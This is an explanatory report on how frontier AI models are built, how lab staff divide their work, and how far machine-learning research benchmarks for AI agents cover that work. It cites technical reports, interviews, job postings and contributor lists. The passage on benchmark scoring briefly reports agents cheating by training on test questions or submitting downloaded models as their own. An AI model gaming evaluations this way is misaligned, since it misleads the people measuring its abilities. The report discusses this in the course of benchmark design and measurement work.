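# What frontier AI developers' staff do, and what machine learning research benchmarks test

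## How a frontier model is made, and what a research benchmark asks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, now usually a large language model, that is among the most capable of its time. Frontier labs are the companies or divisions that train these models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their technical staff gather and clean text, write software that spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, build exercises for the model to practise on, test the results, and debate what to try next.

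Researchers have built benchmarks to test whether AI can do machine learning research. These benchmarks test AI agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a browser. Each benchmark task is a packaged problem with fixed materials, a limit on time or computing power, and a scoring rule. Rising scores are evidence that AI is taking over the labs' work only to the extent that the tasks resemble that work, which the scores don't measure.

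### From raw data to a released model

The leading labs disclose little about their internal procedures, but two developers of open models have given much fuller accounts. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), from the company Reflection, describes Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. Both teams' models compete with strong open models, though the K2 Team concedes a gap in expert-level science. Both accounts cover the process from raw text to release. Neither describes how OpenAI works, and a larger lab may divide its staff quite differently.

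**Data.** The process starts with a large amount of text. Reflection's data staff began with 245 billion raw web pages. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents, which they sorted by subject, filtered, and searched again for near-copies. Together with computer code and scientific documents, this yielded 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Repeating the more valuable material brought the total to 23.8 trillion. The K2 Team also generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. This stage produces a training mixture with a fixed share for each kind of text.

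A large training run is too expensive to experiment with, so researchers and engineers settle most of the training recipe beforehand by testing small models. Their main method is the ablation, which compares runs that differ in one choice to learn what that choice contributes. They usually compare the runs by loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

The Reflection Team's recipe for a model consists of the model's shape, the settings of the training program and the data mixture. The team tests each proposed change to the recipe on a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those that the model uses for any one token). It first fits a curve to the existing recipe, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power spent, L is the loss reached, and a, b and c are constants. The curve gives the computing power that the old recipe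 would have needed to match the changed recipe's loss. Dividing that by the computing power the changed recipe used gives its compute efficiency. A value of 1.10 means that the old recipe would have needed 10% more computing power. The team treats differences of 5% or less as noise, and it accepts a change only if the gain holds reliably along the ladder without harming stability or later test results.

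**Pre-training** is the first and broadest training stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. It takes place on a cluster, a large group of computers wired together to share one job. Each computer in K2's cluster holds eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model with a given recipe on a given set of chips. At every step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely. K2's largest model trained for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens. Beam's pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs.

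Runs of this size fail, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state that staff can test or use to resume the run. K2's software saved one about every 250 steps. The K2 Team counts 40 times during the pre-training of its largest model when the run went back further than the latest checkpoint, mostly after a sudden jump in loss. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past the problem only after going back to an earlier one. The team had deliberately let its monitoring program keep restarting the run this way, because repeated failure at one step alerts an engineer, who then decides how far back to go. Infrastructure staff do much of the work at this stage. They pass on a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant.

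**Mid-training.** Many developers now add a stage in which the model continues to predict text, but on more selective material. K2's largest model was trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning and records of agents at work, while the length of text it could handle at once grew from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that technical reports mention the stage but rarely explain how developers build, filter and weight its data. Most reports therefore reveal little about what staff do during mid-training.

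**Post-training** is all later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skill. Some of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. The task, its tools, its starting state and its scoring rule form a reinforcement learning environment. Someone has to build each environment or write software that builds it.

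K2's staff trained five versions of their largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. They then merged the versions' parameters into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished with fine-tuning. The whole stage took 13.3 days of logged training time. Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning alone, using about 10,500 GPUs and over 100 million attempts. These figures suggest that Reflection's reinforcement learning used more chip time than Beam's pre-training, whereas the K2 Team says that pre-training took most of its computing power. Developers who published in the same month evidently chose to balance the stages differently.

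**Evaluation and release.** Evaluation runs alongside the other stages, though most diagrams put it last. Evaluation staff maintain a harness, the software that gives test tasks to a model, runs its answers or actions, and records scores. They run it on checkpoints as they arrive. During mid-training of K2's 3.7-billion-parameter model, the score on one test of general knowledge fell by about 28 percentage points and recovered by the next checkpoint tested. The loss showed no matching jump, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the drop. Staff also use results to guide further training. Tests of the merged K2 model showed that it coped badly with unfamiliar agent software, and the final fine-tuning targeted that weakness. Reflection also paid for outside help, including 1,500 hours of attempts by contractors to provoke harmful answers, and used earlier failures in training.

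Finally, engineers make the model cheap enough to run by storing its parameters at lower precision and tuning the software that serves it to users. They also prepare documentation. Reflection published Beam's parameters for anyone to download, while a company with a closed model sells access. The K2 release gives some idea of how much work goes into a finished product. Its six models come with the logs of 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints.

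### Researchers, research engineers and infrastructure engineers

Descriptions of this work often use three job titles. A researcher proposes ideas and decides what experiment would test them. A research engineer turns an idea into working code, runs the experiment and reads the results. An infrastructure engineer keeps the cluster, its storage and the shared training software running and fast.

These roles overlap considerably. For example, K2's staff had to choose the batch size for their largest model, which is how much text it processes before each adjustment of its parameters. They tested a target size and half that size, scaled down to small models of three widths, with nine learning rates for each setting. Halving the batch lowered the training loss at every width, but the benefit was smaller on text outside the training set, and at one width it reversed slightly. The staff still decided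 to halve the batch. Designing the comparison is research and launching dozens of small runs is engineering, but the result also affects infrastructure, because the software divides each batch among the chips. One person could do all of this work, or three people could share it.

The contributor list in *K2-Horizon* is also evidence against a strict division between researchers who have ideas and engineers who implement them. Of the 20 core contributors listed under evaluation, 13 also appear under at least one other technical heading. Of the 17 core contributors to post-training methods and infrastructure, 9 also worked on post-training data. The list records workstreams but not job titles or hours, so it doesn't show how anyone divided their time.

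### The anatomy of a benchmark task

Now for the other side of the comparison. The following task is invented, but its parts are typical.

An agent starts in a folder on a computer with one GPU. The folder contains a script that trains a small language model, a few gigabytes of text already split into tokens, and an evaluation program that the agent may run but not alter. The agent receives a short instruction to change the training script so that the model reaches the lowest possible loss on text outside the training set. It has eight hours and no internet access.

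A sensible agent first runs the script unchanged to get a starting loss. It then tries changes such as a different learning rate or a wider model, runs each variant for twenty minutes, keeps what helps, and leaves enough time for one long final run. When time runs out, a grader loads the last checkpoint and measures its loss on hidden text. Suppose the original script reached a loss of 3.60, a human expert reached 3.20, and the agent reached 3.30. If the benchmark gives 0 for matching the script and 1 for matching the expert, the agent scores (3.60 − 3.30) / (3.60 − 3.20), or 0.75.

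Real tasks vary all of these parts. The seven tasks in *1GC-7RC* (2026) allow between 40 and 120 minutes on a single GPU. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starting code. One task in *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is close to the invented one, giving the agent twelve hours and four GPUs to design and train a language model from scratch.

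A benchmark usually has to protect its scoring rule from cheating. In a task from *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the agent may edit one training file, and the grader fails any script that alters the validation text or the interval at which results appear. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions or submitting a finished model downloaded from the internet instead of their own. But such rules also limit what a task can be. A problem is easy to grade when it has fixed data, one number to improve and a short time limit, and much of the work at a lab has none of these. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, contrasts fine-tuning a small, old model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion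 of success.

### What the comparison has to establish

Which parts of the work of making a frontier model do benchmark tasks sample, and how could we tell?

The invented task most resembles one or two ablations that a lab would run on a low rung of the ladder. It uses 8 GPU-hours, while Beam's pre-training used up to about 4.1 million. Labs settle much of a recipe with small experiments, so the difference in compute matters less than the work that other people do for the agent. They collected the text, wrote the evaluation program, kept the machine working and decided that this loss was worth lowering. The agent also needs to lower the loss at only one model size, while Reflection's staff would want to see the gain persist as models grow.

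This is an informal judgement about one task. A general answer needs an estimate of coverage, the share of the kinds of work in a job that a benchmark's tasks represent. Estimating that share requires a list of the work itself, such as the one of over sixty tasks that Epoch AI has drafted. The benchmark's sampling frame, the collection its tasks are drawn from, can't replace this list because it may consist of programming competitions or published papers, which may not resemble a lab's everyday work.

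How much a benchmark appears to cover then depends largely on how the list divides up the work. Zhou and colleagues split AI development into six layers, including pre-training, post-training and cluster management, set one task in each, and say their benchmark has substantial coverage. Yet their pre-training task gives the agent about eight million documents that are already tokenized. Pre-training therefore counts as covered on a list of layers, but a list with separate entries for collecting and filtering text would have nothing under either. Epoch AI considered organising its own list by stages of training but decided against it, partly because some jobs, such as writing code for experiments, occur in several stages and others fit none.

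The entries also need weights, and the work mix can differ depending on whether those weights are shares of staff time, headcount or tasks. For example, an engineer may need only ten minutes to decide how far to rewind a training run that uses thousands of chips, so weighting by staff time would count that decision for very little.

None of this depends on how well AI does the work. Epoch AI gives each task on its list an automation level, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). The list is a claim about what the job contains, while the levels are opinions about AI, so the list could be right even if every level were wrong. Benchmark scores, whether high or low, also don't show how much of the job the tested tasks make up. Zhou and colleagues report that one agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in the Claude Code software, matched or beat the human-built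 reference on all six of their tasks. In Rank and colleagues' tests of post-training, the models that the best agent post-trained averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

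## Task lists, surveys and internal records of the work

Several groups have listed the tasks involved in this work, but estimating how much of it benchmarks cover also requires a weight for each task, and these weights are mostly missing. No frontier lab appears to have published how its staff divide their time between data, coding, planning and other work. The public evidence is mainly a few interviews, a task list compiled by outsiders, and one company's analysis of its own records, each of which measures something slightly different.

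### Eight interviews

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work, for an hour each, for *Automation of AI R&D*, a study done for Epoch AI with funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Owen looked for people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked, or had recently worked, in large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD.

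Each participant described a typical day and then the main tasks in more detail. The interview plan set aside 10 to 20 minutes for this, and most of the remaining time went to predictions about automation and example tests for AI agents. If the interviews kept to the plan, the findings about what the work consists of are based on less than three hours of conversation in total.

Owen sorted the answers by theme and arranged most of the work in a loop. Researchers create hypotheses, design experiments, run them, analyse the results, and start again. Creating hypotheses includes choosing a research direction and planning particular experiments. Designing experiments includes writing the code, and Owen divided this stage into prototype engineering (building a first working version), performance engineering (reworking existing code to improve something measurable, such as speed) and debugging.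 Running experiments consists of organising the computing and monitoring the runs. Outside the loop, six participants discussed the importance of communication, mostly informal talk within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work.

The best-known finding is that engineering takes more time than planning. All eight participants described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and six emphasised that planning and creating hypotheses are very important to a project. No one timed the work, however. Owen inferred from the descriptions that planning takes relatively little dedicated time, but conceded that it's unclear how to measure this because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments.

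The overlap between task categories is a difficulty. If a researcher is coding a new model design and the loss comes out wrong, they guess at a cause, run a quick test and look at the result. Most people would call this debugging, though it includes every step of the research loop. One of Owen's participants put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Under a narrower definition, some of that time would count as planning or analysis. The ordering seems plausible if planning means only the initial choice of what to work on.

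The participants' other estimates differed widely. One thought that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would take over work that fills 60% of their time, while another estimated it would save hours or days on a project lasting several months.

The interviews also provide little information about running experiments at the scale of a frontier lab. Only two participants described organising and monitoring runs as separate jobs, but the work was significant for both. One kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned such work. A lab whose runs occupy thousands of chips probably spends a larger share of its time organising and monitoring them than the average across the eight accounts suggests.

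Owen's two write-ups differ slightly on seniority. The shorter one, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), reports that engineering remained a core part of everyone's work as they became more senior. The full report says that senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into management. One participant said that people in AI who aren't doing engineering are almost always directly managing people who are, which partly reconciles the two accounts. The interviews date from 2024, before coding agents took on much of the coding, so even the ordering may have changed.

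### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs and their tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI points out that almost everything an AI engineer does involves software, so the description excludes very little. Two labs whose staff do completely different mixes of work would therefore look the same in O\*NET.

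Epoch AI's own list, from June 2026, has over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", has three parts:

- **Monitoring runs:** watching training, reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, catching problems, and getting a run back on course.
- **Hardware infrastructure operations:** keeping large clusters healthy, well used and quick to recover.
- **Inference reliability engineering:** keeping the service that runs finished models for users stable, fast and recoverable.

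The third part has no counterpart in Owen's loop, which stops at experiments. A lab with millions of users can't leave it out.

The list comes from a literature review and brainstorming. Its three authors didn't observe staff at work, and they published it in a newsletter whose posts, Epoch AI notes, represent only their authors' views. They call it a first attempt and ask AI researchers to correct it. The automation levels that they gave the tasks have these definitions:

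| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing who does the work or how |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
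| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

The list doesn't show how much time staff spend on each task, and counting its entries is a poor substitute. The authors split a task in two when they thought AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. They also made finer divisions where the work takes "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe. The number of entries in a category therefore depends partly on where the authors expected automation to be uneven, and not on how many hours people spend on that work.

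Agreement between these lists is also not independent confirmation, since Owen commented on Epoch AI's list before it was published. Owen's loop extends a description of experimentation from MLAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether agents can run machine learning experiments. Anyone who uses the loop to judge how well benchmarks cover the work is therefore relying partly on a benchmark designer's idea of the work. Owen checked that idea against eight people's accounts, which helps, but participants may find it easier to describe their work in terms the field already uses.

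### Anthropic's internal records

Epoch AI suggested that labs could sort their internal logs of AI use by task. In September 2026 Anthropic published a related measurement, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to the Mint article *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including documents and Slack messages, and applied Epoch AI's scale. It concluded that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

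Records have a clear advantage over interviews and brainstorming because they document real work at a frontier lab and don't rely on anyone's memory of a typical day. But they capture only work that leaves a trace. An engineer who restarts a failed run may post about the failure, the suspected cause and the fix, while a researcher who spends two days at a whiteboard working out why a method fails may post one line or nothing. Reading and in-person conversations are also hard to see in the records. Slack probably overrepresents work that people have to coordinate or report.

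Records also don't show how long the work took. A message about a ten-minute fix can look much like one about a month-long project. An engineer who delegates to agents can start several pieces of work in an hour, so recorded work can grow while the engineer's hours stay the same. Without knowing how the index weights one piece of work against another, readers can't treat the 26% as a share of staff time.

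Mint's other headline figure is that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work. Both figures divide the work by how much AI does, so they don't show what fraction is data preparation or debugging. Anthropic published one breakdown by purpose, but it covers computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the part of that research driven by AI. Business Today, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Safety's share of staff time could therefore be much higher than 6%.

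Business Today also reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Outside access could help with both problems. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the company's plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees. In an earlier project, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff to estimate how fast the company was developing AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them partly by saying that the details are commercially sensitive. A lab could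 easily object to publishing how its staff spend their time for the same reason.

### Staff surveys and time tracking

A lab could also survey all its researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, includes staff surveys among its 14 proposed metrics for tracking automation. Its sample questions cover how much AI speeds up a task, how many hours a week it saves, and how people's daily tasks have shifted.

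These questions mostly measure what AI has changed. Someone who saves five hours a week on debugging might previously have spent ten hours on it, or thirty. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers can stop reporting a gain once they no longer think of the automated task as part of their job.

METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A survey of how staff spend their hours would have at least some of the same problems, though "how long did you spend in meetings?" is probably easier to answer than "how much faster are you with AI?"

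Owen had suggested measuring time through screen recording. Chan and colleagues develop a similar idea, in which software uses AI to categorise what is on a researcher's screen. The suggested categories include coding, designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analysis, reading, and meetings. Three more cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing their output, and debugging their behaviour. A lab would report the median and mean share of time spent on each category and track how these change.

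The median and mean shares of time are both useful. Suppose two of ten researchers spend the whole week monitoring runs and the other eight do none. The median share is zero and the mean is 20%. The median describes a typical researcher. If everyone works the same hours, the mean gives the share of the group's total time, which is the figure needed to estimate coverage.

The paper acknowledges that time tracking would still miss someone thinking about a problem on the walk home. Tracking also raises privacy concerns, and the share of time spent on each task can shift because a company's priorities change.

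The suggested categories also include none for preparing training data. Staff would record collecting and filtering text as coding or infrastructure, so even a lab that tracked all their time couldn't tell how much went into data. Owen's loop similarly puts creating a dataset under prototype engineering and improving one under performance engineering.

The software also does not exist yet in the form the paper describes, and Chan and colleagues list developing and deploying it as remaining work. They consider headcount easier to obtain, because personnel departments already keep records of staff by role. They would break headcount down by team and exclude business, marketing and legal staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing models.

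### Tasks, hours and headcount

These measures can give different results even when the data are perfect. In a hypothetical group of ten people, each person works 40 hours a week. Five are on the data team, three are on the software team and two are on the team that monitors runs. The software team spends all its time writing code, and the data staff spend half of theirs writing code. The monitoring work is mostly short responses to alerts.

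| Activity | People on that team | Hours spent | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preparing data | 5 (50%) | 100 (25%) | 25 (12.5%) |
| Writing code | 3 (30%) | 220 (55%) | 55 (27.5%) |
| Monitoring runs | 2 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 120 (60%) |

Data preparation involves the most people, coding takes the most hours, and monitoring has the most tasks. Data and coding tasks take four hours each on average, while an alert takes 40 minutes.

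A benchmark made up entirely of coding tasks would therefore cover 55% of this team's hours but only 27.5% of its tasks, assuming it represented the coding well. If AI took over every alert, the team could truthfully report that AI did 60% of its tasks, although this would free only 20% of its hours.

Counting entries on a list would give yet another answer. If each of the three activities has one entry, monitoring makes up a third of the list. If someone splits monitoring into three entries, as Epoch AI splits "Run" into three parts, it makes up three of the five entries, or 60%, even though the team's work hasn't changed.

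## Job postings, contributor lists and insider accounts as evidence

Outsiders can't see a lab's personnel records, but they can read its job postings, its lists of who built a model, its descriptions of how the model was trained, and former employees' accounts of working there. These documents contain a lot of detail about the work, but people wrote them to recruit, give credit or reminisce, not to measure how staff spend their time.

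### Job postings

In May 2026 OpenAI was looking for an engineer to keep its largest reinforcement learning runs going. The posting, *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*, describes a team that decides which new features go into the final run, spends time "babysitting and scaling the final run", and builds features such as memory. The engineer would trace failures through the training data, the evaluation software, the serving systems and the hardware.

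Anthropic and Google have advertised similar work on pre-training. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* calls the job "highly operational" and warns of long days, evenings and weekends when a model is about to launch. The duties include being on call, debugging hardware and networks, building dashboards, and running experiments to make training faster. Google's *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) asks for someone to handle urgent problems in large training runs, improve shared tools, and help researchers navigate the code.

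Some other postings are much narrower. OpenAI's *Training, Process Management Engineer* is a role on a team whose software launches and supervises the many processes in a training job. Another team at OpenAI moves datasets, and eventually checkpoints, around the cluster. These are whole jobs that a simple diagram of model training would probably leave out.

Postings don't show how staff divide their time between these duties. The only apparent time split in Anthropic's posting is "roughly 50/50" between research and engineering, but this describes a suitable candidate's ideal split, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the job will match it. The rest of the posting suggests that daily work depends on what the model needs.

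Job titles are also a poor guide. Anthropic has used the title "Research Engineer" for another pre-training job that involves studying model architecture and optimizers and independently leading small research projects. Parts of a posting may not concern the job. Google's general description of its engineers' work mentions compilers for mobile phones and core search, which have little to do with training Gemini.

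Job postings show which roles a company is trying to fill, which may not match the makeup of its workforce. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports a count done for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

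These are shares of job openings, which can differ widely from shares of current staff. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers and 50 salespeople, and advertises for 20 researchers and 80 salespeople. Research would make up 20% of its openings but 91% of its current staff. Denain and Hutcheson add that one posting could lead to no hires, one or ten. They also found 27 open roles for human data work at xAI and no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Those three labs also use human labellers, but tend to outsource the work or hire for it less visibly.

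The totals also depend on what counts as research. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and about 50 in research. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article based on a separate count, found 708 openings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, and only seven research openings at OpenAI. It put sales and related work at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Different dates could explain part of the gap, but the categories probably matter too. For example, OpenAI places the reinforcement learning job described above in its Research department, but a count by title would class it as engineering because its title includes "Software Engineer".

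The newsletter's author suggests three explanations for the seven openings, one of which is that OpenAI's research phase is over and it's time to ship products. The figure seems to be weak evidence for this. As the author notes, OpenAI could have filled its research teams or recruited privately. The people who train its newest agents may also have "engineer" in their titles.

### GPT-4's contributor list

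Contributor lists cover people who have done the work. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which credits staff under six main technical headings, most of them divided into many smaller lists. Some people appear on several lists, so the following table counts each person once under each main heading where they appear.

| Main heading | People |
|---|---:|
| Pre-training | 68 |
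| Long context (handling long texts) | 8 |
| Vision | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 71 |
| Evaluation and analysis | 128 |
| Deployment | 68 |

The counting rule makes a large difference. *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023), an independent analysis, counted every listing and reached 815, for only 284 different names. Someone with eight small credits counts eight times in the larger total. The list itself also has flaws. Among the adversarial testers, who try to provoke harmful or mistaken answers, two people appear twice and a third appears under his first name only.

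Evaluation has by far the most people, but it didn't necessarily take the most work. Of the 128 people, 25 appear under evaluation only as adversarial testers. Some of them may have spent an afternoon on it, but each counts the same as a person who may have spent a year leading pre-training.

The smaller lists under pre-training are more informative. Data has 36 people, the supervision of training runs 24, optimization and architecture 15, distributed training software 14, cluster scaling 10, and hardware correctness 8. More than twice as many people are therefore credited for data as for optimization and architecture, the group that includes model design. But two of the 36 are also listed under "Legal", so their work on data probably wasn't filtering text. In post-training, 10 of the 23 core contributors have "data" in their role descriptions. The credits name the managers of human data,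 but no outside annotators.

OpenAI's credits list 24 people under "training run babysitting", its name for supervising runs. They include 15 of the 18 core contributors to pre-training, among them the overall lead, and 23 of the 24 have at least one other pre-training credit. At OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, the people who designed and built the training system apparently also watched it run. A job posting couldn't have shown this overlap, because it describes a single opening.

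OpenAI's later credits are harder to use this way. OpenAI sorts the people under "Reasoning Research" for o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, into foundational contributors, leadership and core contributors. These tiers indicate how much someone contributed, but not whether they worked on data, software or experiments.

The K2 Team's 2026 list still names functions, so it can be roughly compared with GPT-4's. About two-thirds of K2's core contributors to evaluation also appear under another technical heading, compared with 8 of 14 (57%) for GPT-4. The overlap is similar even though the teams worked three years apart, one at a company and the other at a university. The groups don't match exactly, since OpenAI's 14 include people who studied GPT-4's economic impact and managed its privacy tests. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that overlapping roles were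 peculiar to OpenAI when it was small.

### An insider's account of OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer and former start-up founder, worked at OpenAI for about a year while it grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. In July 2025, three weeks after leaving, he published *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025). It describes his own experience and makes general claims about the company, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

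French-Owen describes the launch of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the most detail. About eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager took it from the first lines of code to release in seven weeks. They built the isolated environment the agent runs in, made code repositories download faster, and fine-tuned a model to handle code edits. French-Owen also had to forecast how many GPUs the product would need. On the last night, five team members stayed up until four in the morning to deploy the company's main software.

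This is good evidence about turning a model into a product, but much of it isn't about making a frontier model. Chan and colleagues' headcount metric leaves out product staff, so it would exclude most of the Codex engineering, though perhaps not the fine-tuning.

French-Owen writes more generally about training large models. He lists the subject among the things he learned, says he is describing it at a high level, and doesn't claim to have worked on a large run. He says most ideas begin as small experiments, and promising ones go into a bigger run. Experimenters adjust the data mixture as well as the algorithms, while a large run is closer to distributed systems engineering, with strange failures to debug. This is probably a fair summary, since it agrees with Reflection's published method of testing changes on a ladder of models, but it doesn't show how much time anyone spends on small experiments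 or large runs.

French-Owen says that OpenAI's research is very bottom-up. Researchers mostly work on problems that catch their interest, and they tend to neglect those that seem boring or already solved. The leader of the Codex team used to tell him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". When he first asked about plans for the next quarter, he was told there were none, though OpenAI had introduced quarterly plans by the time he wrote.

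French-Owen's own project, Codex, was not entirely bottom-up. Three or four prototypes appeared without central direction, but OpenAI had already set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. He also warns that teams vary greatly and that research, product development and sales run on very different schedules. We can't infer from one engineer's year on the product side how hundreds of researchers choose their experiments.

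He is more reliable on everyday facts. He saw about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues or running agents, and some test suites took around 30 minutes to run on GPUs. He received about ten emails in his whole time there because the company ran on Slack. An index built partly from Slack messages, like Anthropic's, would presumably miss less written communication at such a company than at one that relied on email.

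A former employee also has reasons to leave things out. French-Owen says his account contains no trade secrets, thanks his colleagues warmly and mentions that he might return. While at OpenAI, he couldn't tell outsiders in detail what he was working on. He also left before coding agents could work for hours at a time, so his description of engineering may be out of date.

### What technical reports leave out

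Companies that keep their models closed have good reasons to leave the most useful details about how they made them out of technical reports. OpenAI credits 36 people with work on GPT-4's pre-training data but doesn't describe how they built the dataset. It also withholds the model's size and the hardware used, citing competition and safety. Much of the GPT-4 report covers test results and safety, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's staff spent most of their time on evaluation.

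Outsiders have to estimate even basic facts. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The estimate of the cluster's size relies partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. These images can't show how often the run failed or how many people it took to fix it.

Developers who publish their models' parameters often disclose much more, as Reflection does about its data and the K2 Team about its failed runs. It is hard to tell how far their experience applies to a closed lab. OpenAI used roughly 6 to 16 times as many chips for GPT-4.5 as Reflection used to pre-train Beam, by Epoch AI's estimate. Hardware fails more often as a cluster grows, and a larger lab can hire specialists for problems that a small team handles between other jobs.

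Several leading open developers are Chinese and face different constraints. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They found that ByteDance still wanted experts in Nvidia's software, but for one role it gave priority to people who knew Chinese chips such as Ascend and Cambricon. Z.ai reported training an image model entirely on domestic chips. Making training software work well on several kinds of chip takes engineering time that a lab with a single supplier can spend on other work. But Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs rarely use domestic chips to pre-train large models, which would limit the extra engineering time needed.

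The same postings suggest that Chinese labs hire less experienced staff. Chinese postings require 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at US labs. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 years among postings that state an explicit figure, so a gap remains, but its size depends on how one treats postings that don't. A team of recent graduates may well divide its work differently from a team of experienced staff, even if both publish similar recipes.

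### Where the sources agree

All four kinds of source support the claim that large training runs need close attention from people who can debug several layers of software and hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advertise for such people. OpenAI credited 24 people with this work on GPT-4, French-Owen mentions teams looking after big runs, and the K2 Team describes a run that needed an engineer to decide how far to roll it back. The word "babysitting" appears in OpenAI's posting, the GPT-4 credits and French-Owen's account. All three come from the same company, so their shared wording is weaker evidence than the agreement of Anthropic, Google and the K2 Team.

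The sources also agree that research and engineering overlap. Anthropic advertises a job on the boundary between them, the GPT-4 and K2 lists each credit some people in several areas, and French-Owen describes a spectrum from experimentation to engineering. The evidence that staff try ideas in small runs first is slightly narrower. French-Owen and Reflection describe this practice, and the postings mention designing experiments, but a contributor list can't show the order in which people did things.

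Other claims rest on a single source. Only French-Owen says that OpenAI's researchers mostly follow their own interests. The finding that more than twice as many people worked on pre-training data as on optimization and architecture comes from the 2023 credits for one model. The evidence that research makes up a small share of new openings comes only from job postings, and the two counts give different shares for OpenAI. Detailed figures for filtered documents and rewound training runs come only from open developers, whose clusters may be much smaller than those of the labs of most interest.

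## Preparing pre-training data

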